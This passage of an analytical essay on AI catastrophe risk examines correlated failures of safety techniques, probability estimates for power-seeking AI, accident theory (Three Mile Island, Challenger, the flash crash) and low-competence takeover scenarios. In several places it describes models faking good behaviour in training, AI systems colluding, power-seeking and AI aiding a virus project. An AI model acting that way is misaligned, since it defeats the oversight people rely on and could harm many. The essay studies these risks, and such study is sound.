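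Dung and Mai compared seven techniques with seven failure modes, meaning conditions under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. Three of the techniques are cheap and fit easily into the way companies already train models:

- In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training steers the model towards the answers they prefer.
- In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another AI system does some or all of the rating, following written principles.
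- In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will do better than its teacher.

By their analysis, all three techniques could fail under the same five conditions. AI abilities might become extremely advanced or improve in sudden jumps. A model might learn early in training to feign good behaviour. Later training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, might make it misbehave much more widely. Judging a piece of work might be little easier than doing it. And good behaviour in training might not carry over to new situations. The two techniques that involve a second AI system could also fail if the systems collude.

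A developer who uses all three techniques therefore has something closer to one barrier than to three. Dung and Mai attribute the overlap to the shared training process and to the techniques' reliance on evaluating a task being easier than doing it.

Other combinations look better, such as debate with representation engineering. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers look for patterns of activity inside a model that go with a concept such as honesty, and alter them. Dung and Mai think that debate could expose a deceptive model that representation engineering might miss, and that representation engineering avoids several of debate's weaknesses. Nobody yet knows whether the two would work well together, and as far as Dung and Mai knew, no developer had built debate into a leading general-purpose model.

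They find the fewest failure modes in the two most expensive approaches. One is Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions but does not pursue goals. The other is iterated amplification, in which a person breaks hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems and uses the results to train a stronger system. Expense is also one of the seven failure modes, because a company that fears falling behind may not pay for safety.

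Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on reasoning rather than measured failure rates. Two techniques can share a failure mode that almost never occurs, so β can't be estimated by counting shared failure modes. They also left out monitoring, safety evaluations and governance, so their results don't show that the barriers in the grain example would fail together. Deception is the most likely shared cause of failure across the techniques and the barriers, since a model that fakes good behaviour in training could do the same in a test.

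### Six premises or four survival stories

Estimates of the overall danger from AI also rely on multiplication, but what people multiply is often not barriers. Carlsmith asked how likely it was that AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 by seeking power over people. He divided the question into six premises, and gave each a probability on the assumption that the ones before it were true:

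1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy, and that make plans with a good understanding of how power works (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
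4. Some of the deployed systems seek power in ways that together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

"Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?" multiplies the probabilities of six premises to get about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. Low and high guesses for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and the central estimate of its author, Joe Carlsmith, moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

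The first three of these six premises concern technology and incentives rather than human failures, and their joint probability is about 21%. People's failure to prevent or contain the damage matters mainly in the premises about trillion-dollar losses and the spread to all of humanity. If the first three premises hold, the chance that both of these follow is 65% × 40%, or 26%. Carlsmith's 5% estimate is therefore low mostly because dangerous systems may never arrive or may be easy enough to align, and much less because of confidence that people would stop them.

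Cappelen and colleagues start from survival. They describe four stories in which humanity comes through:

- In a technical plateau, the science proves too hard for anyone to build extremely powerful AI.
- In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research.
- In alignment, powerful systems exist but have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
- In oversight, people reliably detect and disable the systems that would destroy it.

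They treat the stories as layers in the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents, associated with the psychologist James Reason, in which harm gets through only where the holes in all the layers line up. Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. The table below gives their calculations for five imaginary people. Each of the first four percentages is the chance that a story saves humanity if the stories to its left have failed.

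| Imaginary person | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.88% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.61% |

The pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although their estimates for each story differ only by a factor of nine. Cappelen and colleagues reject the strong optimist's numbers because they see serious obstacles to every story. AI is attracting a lot of money and talent, a ban would need worldwide agreement, powerful systems may compete with people for resources, and human overseers and off switches can fail. They conclude that the chance of destruction is significant, "say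 at least 5%". Someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance must give alignment and oversight together more than 75% to keep the chance of destruction below 5%.

Sceptics dispute whether 75% is unreasonably confident. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect ordinary engineering controls to work, would probably not find it high. The totals are also not comparable with Carlsmith's. His deadline is 2070, while Cappelen and colleagues look thousands of years ahead and use "destroyed" to mean extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices.

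The probability of catastrophe is a product of conditional probabilities, whether an argument lists premises for doom or stories of survival. In an appendix, Carlsmith reversed his own argument, using premises on which things go well, and got a probability of about 95% that they do. The framing changes who has to explain their position. A reader given six premises for doom looks for a weak one, and Cappelen and colleagues chose survival stories partly so that sceptics would have to say how humanity survives. That is a fair demand, but it isn't evidence that any of the stories will fail.

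The failures can easily share a cause here too. To fill in the last column before the total, the strong optimist must claim that oversight would still work nine times out of ten in a world where the science succeeded and both the ban and alignment failed. But whatever defeated alignment might also make oversight harder. Cappelen and colleagues accept that the obstacles overlap, since systems in conflict with humanity would be harder both to align and to control.

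### The multiple-stage fallacy

The best-known objection to this kind of calculation began with the statistician Nate Silver's estimate, in August 2015, that Donald Trump had at most a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. According to *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, Silver listed six stages that Trump had to get through and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to about 1.6%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them, so Silver's method implied a 25% chance that he would pass the last two and win. Prediction markets put his chance at 75%.

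Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of extinction from AI, used the case in *The multiple stage fallacy* to caution against the general practice of listing the stages on the way to an outcome, giving each a probability and multiplying them into a small number. His main complaint, quoted in Jeff Kaufman's blog post *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), is that people give the later stages the wrong probabilities because they don't imagine a world in which all the earlier stages have already happened. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver was still picturing the weak candidate of August 2015 rather than one who had been winning until March.

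The sceptic who multiplies four 0.01s together makes the same mistake if the barriers share a cause. In the grain example with β at 0.1, the first barrier fails with probability 1%. If it fails, the probability that the second fails is about 11%, because the shared cause may have made the first one fail. The probability is about 93% for the third barrier if the first two have failed, and above 99.9% for the fourth if the first three have. Multiplying these four probabilities gives 1 in 1,000.

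Carlsmith lists two further dangers. People hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so each added premise tends to lower the overall probability. The conclusion may also be true even if some of the premises are false. For example, AI systems less sophisticated than those in his first premise might also seek power.

One weakness of the objection is that multiplying conditional probabilities always gives the right answer if the inputs are right. Even the Arbital article, which calls the fallacy "purported", says Silver's low estimate may have been reasonable in advance, since Trump's nomination surprised many people. It says the more likely error was giving Trump only a 50% chance at each of the last two stages once he had passed the first four.

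Carlsmith replies that some events really do require many things to happen, and that reducing an argument to one or two premises can hide them. A bias in one method also doesn't show that another method is better. He tried a shorter version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. But he had chosen the numbers to be consistent with his longer argument, so the match is weak support, and he says the exercise doesn't do much to remove bias. He would add a percentage point or two for routes that skip a premise.

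A forum post, *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy*, describes the opposite error, in which a long list of alternatives makes something look too likely. The ordinary-deployment side is more prone to this error. If someone lists twenty independent routes to catastrophe and gives each a 5% chance, the chance that at least one occurs is 64%. At 1% each it would be 18%, and few people can tell a 5% scenario from a 1% scenario by thinking about it. Listing many survival stories can likewise make catastrophe look too unlikely. Eight stories at 50% each would lower the moderate optimist's chance of destruction from 6.25% to 0.4%, even if the four added stories only reworded the original four.

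### Evidence for each step

The length of the list matters less if there is separate evidence for each item on it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, set out a possible sequence of failures for a misaligned AI system that acts on its own:

1. Alignment fails, so the system departs from its designers' aims or limits.
2. Evaluation misses the danger, or its findings don't influence the decision to deploy.
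3. Containment leaves the system with a way to affect the outside world.
4. Governance allows the deployment despite the risk.
5. Intervention comes too late or achieves too little.
6. Preservation or recovery fails, and the damage becomes permanent.

They don't present these as stages that every disaster must pass through. A malicious user, for example, can do harm with a system that follows instructions perfectly, so alignment doesn't have to fail. The grain famine could also happen without the last step.

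Sienicki and Sienicki don't estimate probabilities, and they insist that evidence for one step doesn't support the whole sequence. If a model deceives its testers in a laboratory, that is evidence about alignment and perhaps about evaluation. It doesn't show that the model could get past access restrictions, or that people couldn't recover from the damage. The same rule applies to sceptics. A company's good record of catching faults before release isn't evidence that it could shut down a system once thousands of firms relied on it.

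Even good evidence about every step would not be enough to calculate the probability of the whole chain. Testing each barrier separately can give an estimate of q, but estimating β requires exercises or real incidents in which several barriers face the same problem at the same time.

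## Can serious accidents happen when everyone does their job?

Investigators have reconstructed some industrial accidents almost minute by minute, so we can ask what each person knew and whether a competent colleague would have acted differently. The sociologist Charles Perrow studied such records for his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, in which he argued that some accidents are bound to happen eventually in certain kinds of system, even if designers, managers and operators all do their jobs properly. If AI systems are of that kind, a serious AI accident could happen without even one failure by the common-practice standard, let alone a chain of them.

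### Complexity and coupling

*Accidents, Normal* (Perrow, 2001) defines the two features of a system that the theory depends on. The first is *interactive complexity*, which means that the system's parts can affect one another in ways its designers didn't plan and its operators can't easily see. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another is complex in this sense, because a fault in one place can cause trouble somewhere unexpected. An assembly line is linear, so when a machine in the middle breaks, it is easy to see what has stopped and why.

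*Tight coupling* means there is little slack between the parts of a system. Steps have to happen in a fixed order and without delay, and a substitute is available only if somebody planned for one. A university is loosely coupled, since another teacher can take over a class and a dean can put off a decision.

| | Linear | Complex |
|---|---|---|
| **Tightly coupled** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, space missions |
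| **Loosely coupled** | Assembly lines, most manufacturing | Universities, research firms |

Complexity lets small failures combine in ways nobody has prepared for. A plant with 1,000 parts has about 500,000 possible pairs of failures and 166 million possible sets of three, so engineers can test every part but not every combination. Tight coupling then lets the trouble spread before anyone understands it. An accident is easier to deal with, or at least to understand, when a system has only one of these features. For example, it may be impossible to stop a dam from failing, but people can tell why it is failing.

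Adding safety devices doesn't necessarily help, because they are also parts that can fail or mislead. Better management doesn't entirely solve the problem either. Tight coupling requires fast decisions from the centre, while complexity requires people on the spot to use their own judgement, and Perrow doubts that one organisation can do both.

### Three Mile Island, step by step

The theory grew out of an accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which began at 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979. *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (Perrow, 1981) gives the fullest account of what the operators could see. Perrow had also written a paper for the presidential commission that investigated the accident.

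A faulty valve had probably let water into the equipment that purified the plant's water, and the flow that carried heat away from the reactor stopped. The reactor shut itself down, but a reactor core stays hot after shutdown and still needs cooling. Backup pumps should have taken over, but according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), closed valves had cut off both backup lines. Staff had shut two valves for a routine test and left them shut. The operators could have known the valves were shut, and Perrow calls this the most blatant operator error of the accident, though apparently not an important cause. The plant had one or two thousand valves, and operators testified that one or two would sometimes be in the wrong position for no good reason.

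When pressure rose in the reactor at Three Mile Island, a relief valve opened as designed. It should have closed about ten seconds later, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The TMI-2 Accident*, but it stuck open and cooling water escaped through it. The operators had no clear sign of this, because the indicator on their panel showed only whether the valve had received a signal to close. Readings from the drain pipe would normally have revealed the leak, but they were unreliable because the valve had already been leaking for weeks.

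Emergency pumps then started automatically and forced water into the reactor, and the operators cut the flow to about half. By all accounts this was the most serious error, because the core was losing water. But no instrument showed the water level in the core. The operators judged it from the level in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the pressure of the cooling water, and steam in the core had made that reading misleading. They saw the tank filling and feared it would fill completely, which can damage the system. They also had to decide how much water to pump before they could tell what kind of accident it was.

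A warning might have helped the operators at Three Mile Island. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had cut back the same pumps. Their reactor was running at only 9% of capacity, and they found the fault before it did any damage. Engineers at the manufacturer, Babcock and Wilcox, then asked for a warning to go to every plant with this equipment, but the request stalled for months in the customer-service division. When an engineer caught a manager from that division at the water cooler, the manager said something like "it's okay, no problem" and hurried off, and the engineer couldn't tell what was okay. The manager later insisted that communication hadn't failed and that other work had been more urgent. Perrow agrees, and says that everyone at the company did what they were supposed to do. That is hard to accept in full,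 because several engineers had recognised the danger and one kept calling for an answer.

The operators had better evidence about 32 minutes into the accident, when thermometers at the core went past the top of their range, 700°F, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents*. They blamed faulty instruments. Six minutes later they switched off pumps that had been draining the reactor building for nearly half an hour, without asking where all the water was coming from. Some instruments really were faulty that morning, and so many alarms were sounding that staff had to turn some off. But Perrow also says that a newcomer's insight, about two hours in, saved the rest of the core. So the control room had enough information for someone who hadn't already settled on another explanation to see what was wrong.

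More than half of the core melted in the Three Mile Island accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* reports that the small releases of radioactivity had no detectable health effects.

### Errors that appear afterwards

The presidential commission criticised almost everyone but named the operators' actions as the major cause. Consultants who studied the accident for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission instead traced the operators' errors to poor equipment design, information, emergency procedures and training, and found no deficiency in the operators themselves.

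Perrow calls most operator mistakes in such accidents "retrospective errors". Operators presumably depart from the manual quite often. When this works, nobody notices and the manual stays the same. Investigators find the broken rule and call the decision an error only if it turns out badly. After Three Mile Island, the manufacturer issued new instructions that favoured keeping the emergency pumps running. Several months later, operators at another plant followed them with dangerous results, and the instructions went back to something closer to the old ones.

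Blaming operators is also convenient because it calls for better operators rather than an expensive redesign. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from industrial disasters to AI, similarly criticizes approaches to AI safety that push responsibility onto front-line developers or consumers.

Even so, some people at Three Mile Island did fail. Staff had left three backup pumps out of service for two weeks, which broke federal regulations, and Perrow himself writes that people at all levels of the company didn't appear to have tried very hard to prevent accidents. He thinks this was fairly normal in complex industries, and if so, much of it wouldn't count as failure by the common-practice standard. Three Mile Island is therefore good evidence that a serious accident can happen under normal practice, but poor evidence that one can happen when everyone does everything right.

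### Weaknesses that wait

The psychologist James Reason, whose "Swiss cheese" model Cappelen and colleagues borrowed for their survival stories, distinguished active failures from latent weaknesses. Active failures are mistakes by people in direct contact with the system, such as pilots or control-room staff, and they usually take effect at once. Latent weaknesses are flaws that designers, managers and regulators leave in the defences, sometimes years before an accident, such as a misleading instrument or a shortage of trained staff. They usually do no harm on their own. At Three Mile Island, the valve indicator was a latent weakness, and cutting back the emergency pumps was an active failure.

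Reason's model partly fits the stacked-failure view, because an accident happens only when several holes line up. But a hole isn't always somebody's lapse. The plant had added the valve indicator as an improvement, after the valve had failed once and operators had no easy way to check it. Choosing a cheap indicator was probably an ordinary way to save money. Reason's model is also more hopeful than Perrow's theory about prevention, because an organisation can find and repair latent weaknesses before an accident, though Perrow would add that the repairs can introduce new ones.

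### How NASA got used to damaged seals

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, argued against launching *Challenger* the next morning. They feared that rubber seals called O-rings would fail in the cold. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven astronauts.

The people involved in the 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger were competent and experienced, and they sincerely believed that it was safe to fly. In a 1996 book, the sociologist Diane Vaughan rejected the explanation that managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. Engineers had openly recorded damage to the O-rings on earlier flights. Each time the shuttle came back safely, the damage looked more acceptable, and by 1986 people who wanted a delay had to prove that the launch was unsafe.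 Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) uses her book as its starting point.

Perrow doesn't count *Challenger* as a normal accident because he thinks designers, managers and workers made large mistakes and the disaster was clearly avoidable. He and Vaughan, another sociologist, disagree partly because they apply different standards. On Vaughan's account, the staff followed their organisation's procedures, so by its rules they did their jobs, whereas Perrow asks whether they could have prevented the accident.

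A whole industry can drift in this way without anyone falling below the common-practice standard, because normal practice drifts too. Barkett and colleagues think this could be happening in AI. They list four causes of drift:

- commercial pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle;
- people treat a record without disasters as proof of safety;
- the division of labour keeps warnings from those who could act on them;
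- outside oversight loses its independence.

Barkett and colleagues argue that all four are present at the leading AI laboratories. For example, the laboratories write their own safety policies, run the tests and enforce the results. They compare this with the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019. Boeing's own employees had done much of the safety analysis that the US aviation regulator was supposed to oversee.

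This is an analogy, and Barkett and colleagues concede that "consistency is not proof". The same facts would also fit laboratories that are learning under difficult conditions. To tell learning from drift, they suggest checking whether changes to laboratories' safety policies follow new information about safety or moves by competitors. They leave that study to future work.

### Organisations that rarely fail

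Some organisations run complex, dangerous operations for years with very few serious accidents. From the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied air traffic control, naval aircraft carriers and nuclear power operations to find out how. The researchers called these high-reliability organisations. They train constantly, give important jobs to more than one person, make safety a goal at every level, and study small errors before they become large ones.

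They also reward people for reporting their own mistakes. In one well-known case, a sailor on an American carrier reported that he had lost a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Aircraft in the air had to land elsewhere until the crew found it, and the next day his superiors commended him at a formal ceremony. Carriers also have an answer to Perrow's dilemma about central control. Officers give orders in routine operations, but in an emergency authority can pass to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank.

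Perrow accepts that commercial flying has become about as safe as a risky activity can be. But he attributes part of the improvement to looser coupling, since rules that keep aircraft apart and confine them to narrow routes gave controllers more slack. Both schools may therefore be right about air traffic control. Aircraft carriers are harder for his theory to explain, though a navy can afford training and backup that few companies would pay for.

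That cost matters to the dispute about AI because, if high reliability is possible but rare, an organisation can fall well short of it without doing worse than its peers. Everyone there could then meet the usual standard and still have an accident that training and a reporting culture might have prevented.

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using accidents and near misses in the US nuclear forces. These forces look like a promising case for the high-reliability school because they had strict discipline, elaborate backups and strong reasons to avoid mistakes. By Perrow's account, Sagan found high-reliability theory inadequate. Training was ineffective, the organisations often failed to learn from accidents, and group interests and the pressure to keep operations going took priority over safety. Sagan later argued that backups and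 safety devices may do more harm than good.

Perrow is not a neutral judge of this result. None of the near misses led to an accidental nuclear war, but a high-reliability researcher can credit the safeguards for that and Perrow can credit luck.

### Problems with Perrow's theory

Critics often say the theory is hard to test. If normal accidents are inevitable but rare, a long safe record doesn't refute it, and people can easily label a system complex after it has failed. Perrow cites a 1999 study by Wolf and Berniker that measured complexity and coupling in chemical plants and supported his theory. But his early forecasts were too gloomy. In 1981 he expected the rarity of these accidents to protect people for only another five or ten years, yet Three Mile Island is still the most serious accident in American commercial nuclear power.

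A more damaging problem for anyone using Perrow's theory against the stacked-failure view is that he doesn't count the worst industrial disasters as system accidents. The 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people by his figures. He classes Bhopal and Chernobyl with *Challenger*, as avoidable accidents caused by large mistakes. The system accidents he lists caused deaths and damage, but none was a catastrophe even by his much lower standard. A sceptic can fairly reply that accidents do happen without anyone being at fault, but that the worst ones have required large mistakes.

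Later writers often blur this distinction. For example, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) write in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* that Chernobyl unfolded very much as Perrow had outlined, but Perrow himself classed it differently.

### Trading programs and AI agents

The 2010 flash crash shows what a normal accident among automated systems might look like. On 6 May, a large investor used a program to sell futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. US market regulators found that the program set its pace by trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster. Prices collapsed within minutes. An automatic five-second pause in trading stopped the fall in the futures market.

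Most of the programs did roughly what their owners wanted, but no firm could see how all the others would react, and events moved too fast for people to work it out. The pause helped because it gave people more time to respond. But the crash isn't a clear example of an accident in which everyone did their job. Using a program that ignored price may have been careless even by the standards of the time, and in 2015 US authorities charged a London trader with market manipulation that they said had contributed to the crash. He later pleaded guilty, though researchers dispute how much difference he made.

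Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, argued that many AI systems were likely to fail in this way, perhaps more so than nuclear plants. AI systems are hard to understand from outside, they act quickly, and the people who build and run them have goals besides safety. The systems' opacity also makes it harder to learn from near misses, because operators may not know what one would look like. Maas allowed for exceptions, such as programs that advise on prison sentences. Such a program can be badly biased, but its advice has no effect until a person acts on it, and that person usually has time to check it. He worried most about competitive settings such as warfare, where rival systems reacting to each other might start a "flash war".

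In 2023 Bianchi and colleagues classified AI as a complex but loosely coupled system, because few products connected one model to another. They expected no fatal risks any time soon, but thought a normal accident would eventually happen as these connections multiplied. AI agents now act on one another's output, which weakens the reason for calling AI loosely coupled. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists failures in which one agent's error spreads through others, and warns that tests of single agents cannot predict them.

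Coupling is partly a design choice. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that a car controlled through a language model should ask the driver to confirm each operation, which would loosen the coupling between the model and the brakes. But *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) points out that there can be a tradeoff, because decentralising a system loosens its coupling but makes it more complex, while centralising it does the reverse. If the forty grain firms in the invented example each used a different model, that would remove one shared cause of failure, but the models' interactions would be harder to foresee.

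Dietterich (2018) applies the high-reliability school's ideas to AI. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* argues that wherever an error could be catastrophic, the people and the AI system must work together as a high-reliability organisation. That may be realistic for a hospital or a power company, but it is less realistic for everyone who can download a model. Bianchi and colleagues think the number of groups using AI makes high reliability less likely. Developers don't always aim for it. Grey and Segerie complain that AI development often follows the "move fast and break things" habits of consumer software, where a failure is usually an inconvenience.

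### From a large accident to a catastrophe

None of these theories shows that an accident could destroy civilisation. Perrow uses "catastrophic potential" to mean the potential to kill hundreds of people at once or contaminate large areas of land. In the AI dispute, a catastrophe is an event that affects at least about 800 million people.

He also thinks that even his kind of catastrophe is hard to bring about. At Bhopal a large amount of poisonous gas escaped, the wind carried it towards people in flimsy houses, and nobody had warned them. The US government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as bad, but in each case some other condition was missing. For an AI accident to be catastrophic, a system would likewise have to fail in a surprising way, and the failure would also have to affect something that billions of people depend on and last long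 enough that they couldn't find a substitute.

Barkett and colleagues say that a large enough AI failure might leave no chance to recover and learn, but their three historical cases can't show this, since people recovered from all of them. Accident theory is also of little use for understanding a misaligned system that works against the people trying to stop it.

The most reassuring evidence comes from the start of 2000, when many people feared that computers unable to handle the new date would fail together. There were many failures, but they stayed isolated, in large part because of widespread repairs beforehand. Perrow also concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than he and others had thought, more like a web with many alternative routes than a single machine. This evidence is less reassuring for AI if the alternative routes come to rely on the same few models.

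## How careful are the people who use and supervise AI?

Perrow studied accidents that can happen even when people do their jobs. But many people do their jobs badly, and some writers think AI is more likely to cause a catastrophe that way. On this view, the likely-chain position, a system doesn't have to be very clever to do enormous damage if the people in charge of it are careless enough.

### Weaker defenders and weaker AI

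*The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that most well-known stories about AI taking over the world have fairly competent defenders, so the AI has to be extraordinary to beat them. (ASI, or artificial superintelligence, is AI far more capable than the best people.) According to the post, many of these stories look like attempts to persuade readers who think that competent people would win. That may be a good way to persuade a sceptic, but it isn't evidence of how competent the real defenders would be.

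The post is about what a moderately capable AI could do to a civilisation that responds badly to new dangers. In its main example, AI systems with recognisably bad goals work with human sympathisers on an engineered virus. The systems are slightly better than people at scientific work but can't improve themselves rapidly. The research is slow, and some of it appears on public blogs. The people who worry about it have no power to stop it, and those who could are busy, believe the danger is overblown, or are taking part.

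Other examples in the post depend even less on the AI. A government official orders a laboratory to switch off its safety filters because they are hurting the country's industry. A company leaves out a safety technique that would raise its costs by 2%. A laboratory's secrets leak to a group that has no safety culture.

The software developer Matthew Honnibal calls a similar outcome a "clownpocalypse". AI Minor News' *Are AI Agents Leading Us to a 'Foolish Apocalypse'?* (2026) summarises his idea as a security catastrophe caused by a series of foolish, avoidable mistakes as AI agents make attacks cheaper.

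The AI doesn't have to be hostile, either. In the grain story, mediocre purchasing software could cause the famine if the firms believed the sales pitch and fired every buyer who knew how to do the job without it.

Nearly all these stories involve several human failures, and some involve malice, so they challenge only the assumption that a chain of failures is improbable. If they are right, danger could also come sooner than most forecasts imply, because it wouldn't require superhuman AI.

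Some readers think the post exaggerates how competent the people in the existing stories are. One commenter reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the takeover scenario *AI 2027*, doesn't regard the US government in it as competent. Another suspects that much of the wider disagreement about AI is about organisations. In this commenter's view, pessimists may agree with optimists that some technique could make AI safe, but doubt that anyone will use it properly.

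### Failures ranked by embarrassment

A 2023 LessWrong post, *AI x-risk, approximately ordered by embarrassment*, ranks five routes to disaster by how embarrassed humanity should be by each. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, which in the post includes any disaster that plausibly kills at least 90% of people.

| Scenario | What happens | How embarrassing |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Developers never find a reliable way to stop models from helping with certain tasks, and someone uses one in a terrorist attack | Extremely: people hardly tried |
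| Dangerous characters | A model imitates an angry or villainous person and does something terrible, after harmless episodes have taught people to ignore such behaviour | About as bad |
| Oversight failure | People hand control to systems that they can judge only by short-term results, and can't take it back | Comparable to climate change |
| Deceptive alignment | A model behaves well in training while keeping different goals | Not very |
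| Sudden self-improvement | A model's abilities leap past safety measures that had been working | Hardly at all, if people had prepared seriously |

The post calls the ranking subjective and somewhat unserious, but it fits this dispute well because embarrassment roughly measures how far people have fallen below a standard. The misuse scenario would require something like developers racing so hard that they released models without extensive testing, which would fail the common-practice standard if their competitors did test. The climate-change comparison mainly involves the coordination standard, since it is about short-term thinking and poor coordination.

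In the deceptive case, people would have acted on the belief that burdensome precautions need strong evidence of harm first, which is reasonable for most people in most circumstances, according to the post. Catastrophe might therefore involve a long chain of blunders or none that a competent person would recognise at the time.

The post's most useful point is about the number of people who are able to make a mistake. If one person's mistake can cause a catastrophe, it isn't enough for the mistake to be obvious to nearly everyone. It has to be obvious to every person who could make it. Suppose that 1,000 people could each release a dangerous model, and that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is

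1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Almost everyone in that group is careful, and a typical member would do nothing wrong in any given year. A commenter on the post imagines an exception, in which an employee at a leading company tries to win an online argument about whether AI is dangerous by connecting the company's newest model to a program that pranksters have told to destroy the world.

A catastrophe of this kind would involve only one human failure, so it would be a counterexample to the claim that catastrophe needs a chain of them. It wouldn't be an example of ordinary deployment, since the employee is grossly negligent. The sceptic's best reply is that barriers exist to keep any one person from having that much power, and that 1,000 is far too high a number. This reply is weaker for models that anyone can download.

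### Could disorder stop the damage?

A commenter on the low-competence post objects that, without superhuman AI, a disaster that kills everyone is much less likely. AI research also depends on chip factories, laboratories and many other things working, so a wide range of disasters would be bad enough to halt AI development but not to kill everyone.

In the commenter's example, AI programs become good at breaking into computers but not at writing secure code. The internet fills with scams, viruses and plausible nonsense until it is almost unusable. People go back to paper, and companies mostly stop making chips. The AI does great harm, but it also destroys the conditions that would have let it become more dangerous.

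This is a good objection to the claim that careless people and mediocre AI could cause extinction, but a poor one to the claim that they could cause a catastrophe. A world without a usable internet or a supply of new chips would have trouble paying wages and moving food, and 800 million people could easily suffer serious harm. The objection also assumes that disorder would damage AI development at least as much as everything else, but a rich company with its own power supply and a closed network might keep developing AI for some time.

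Another commenter hopes for a near miss that does severe damage and frightens organisations into being careful, but expects tired, rushed and excited people to go on making elementary mistakes even then. This hope partly conflicts with the premise of the post, because the people who responded badly to earlier signs of danger would have to respond well to this one. But a disaster that has killed people and lost an organisation money is harder to ignore than a warning, so the hope isn't unreasonable.

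### What has caused harm so far

The argument about competence needs evidence about real people. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, studied records from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that had gathered more than 1,200 incidents and near misses since November 2020. Hoffmann, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found six ways in which using AI leads to harm. Someone intends the harm in half of them:

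- harm by design, where a developer builds a harmful system, such as an app that makes fake nude pictures of real people;
- misuse, where a user does harm with a system that its developer meant for something else;
- attacks on AI systems, where an outsider interferes with the system itself.

In the other half, nobody does:

- AI failures, such as errors, malfunctions and biased results;
- failures of human oversight, where a person working with the system doesn't catch its mistakes;
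- integration harm, where the system works as intended but does damage in the setting where people use it.

Hoffmann then classified a random sample of 200 incidents. AI failures played a part in 89 of them, far more than any other mechanism. In another 48, someone had intended harm, but outsiders couldn't tell whether the system was harmful by design or a user had misused it. Some incidents involved more than one mechanism.

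These counts are only a rough guide to how careful people are, because Hoffmann sorts harm by intention. Harm from a system its developer tested thoroughly and harm from one its developer barely tested could both be counted under AI failures. Hoffmann accepts that negligence and recklessness lie between intended and unintended harm, and treats doubtful cases as unintended unless there is evidence of intent. The database also relies on journalists, who prefer dramatic events.

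Hoffmann says that if people followed the developer's instructions, then the AI failures mean that existing methods of testing and managing risk are not good enough, that developers and operators are not using them properly, or both. Only improper use of these methods is a failure by the common-practice standard. It is often hard to tell which explanation applies because there are still few agreed standards for testing AI.

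Two cases of integration harm show more clearly how ordinary deployment can cause damage without a malfunction or an inattentive operator. Starbucks used a scheduling system that matched staff to the number of customers it expected. The system saved money, but workers' shifts changed constantly and at short notice, and their hours and pay varied widely from week to week. Police in Chicago installed microphones that detect gunfire, which led to about 70 extra dispatches a day. As a result, officers reached emergency callers later and were less likely to make an arrest.

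A sceptic could reply that Starbucks should have asked its staff first. Hoffmann recommends something similar, an impact assessment in which the operator identifies who might be harmed and consults them before deployment. But skipping an assessment is a failure by the common-practice standard only if similar companies normally do one.

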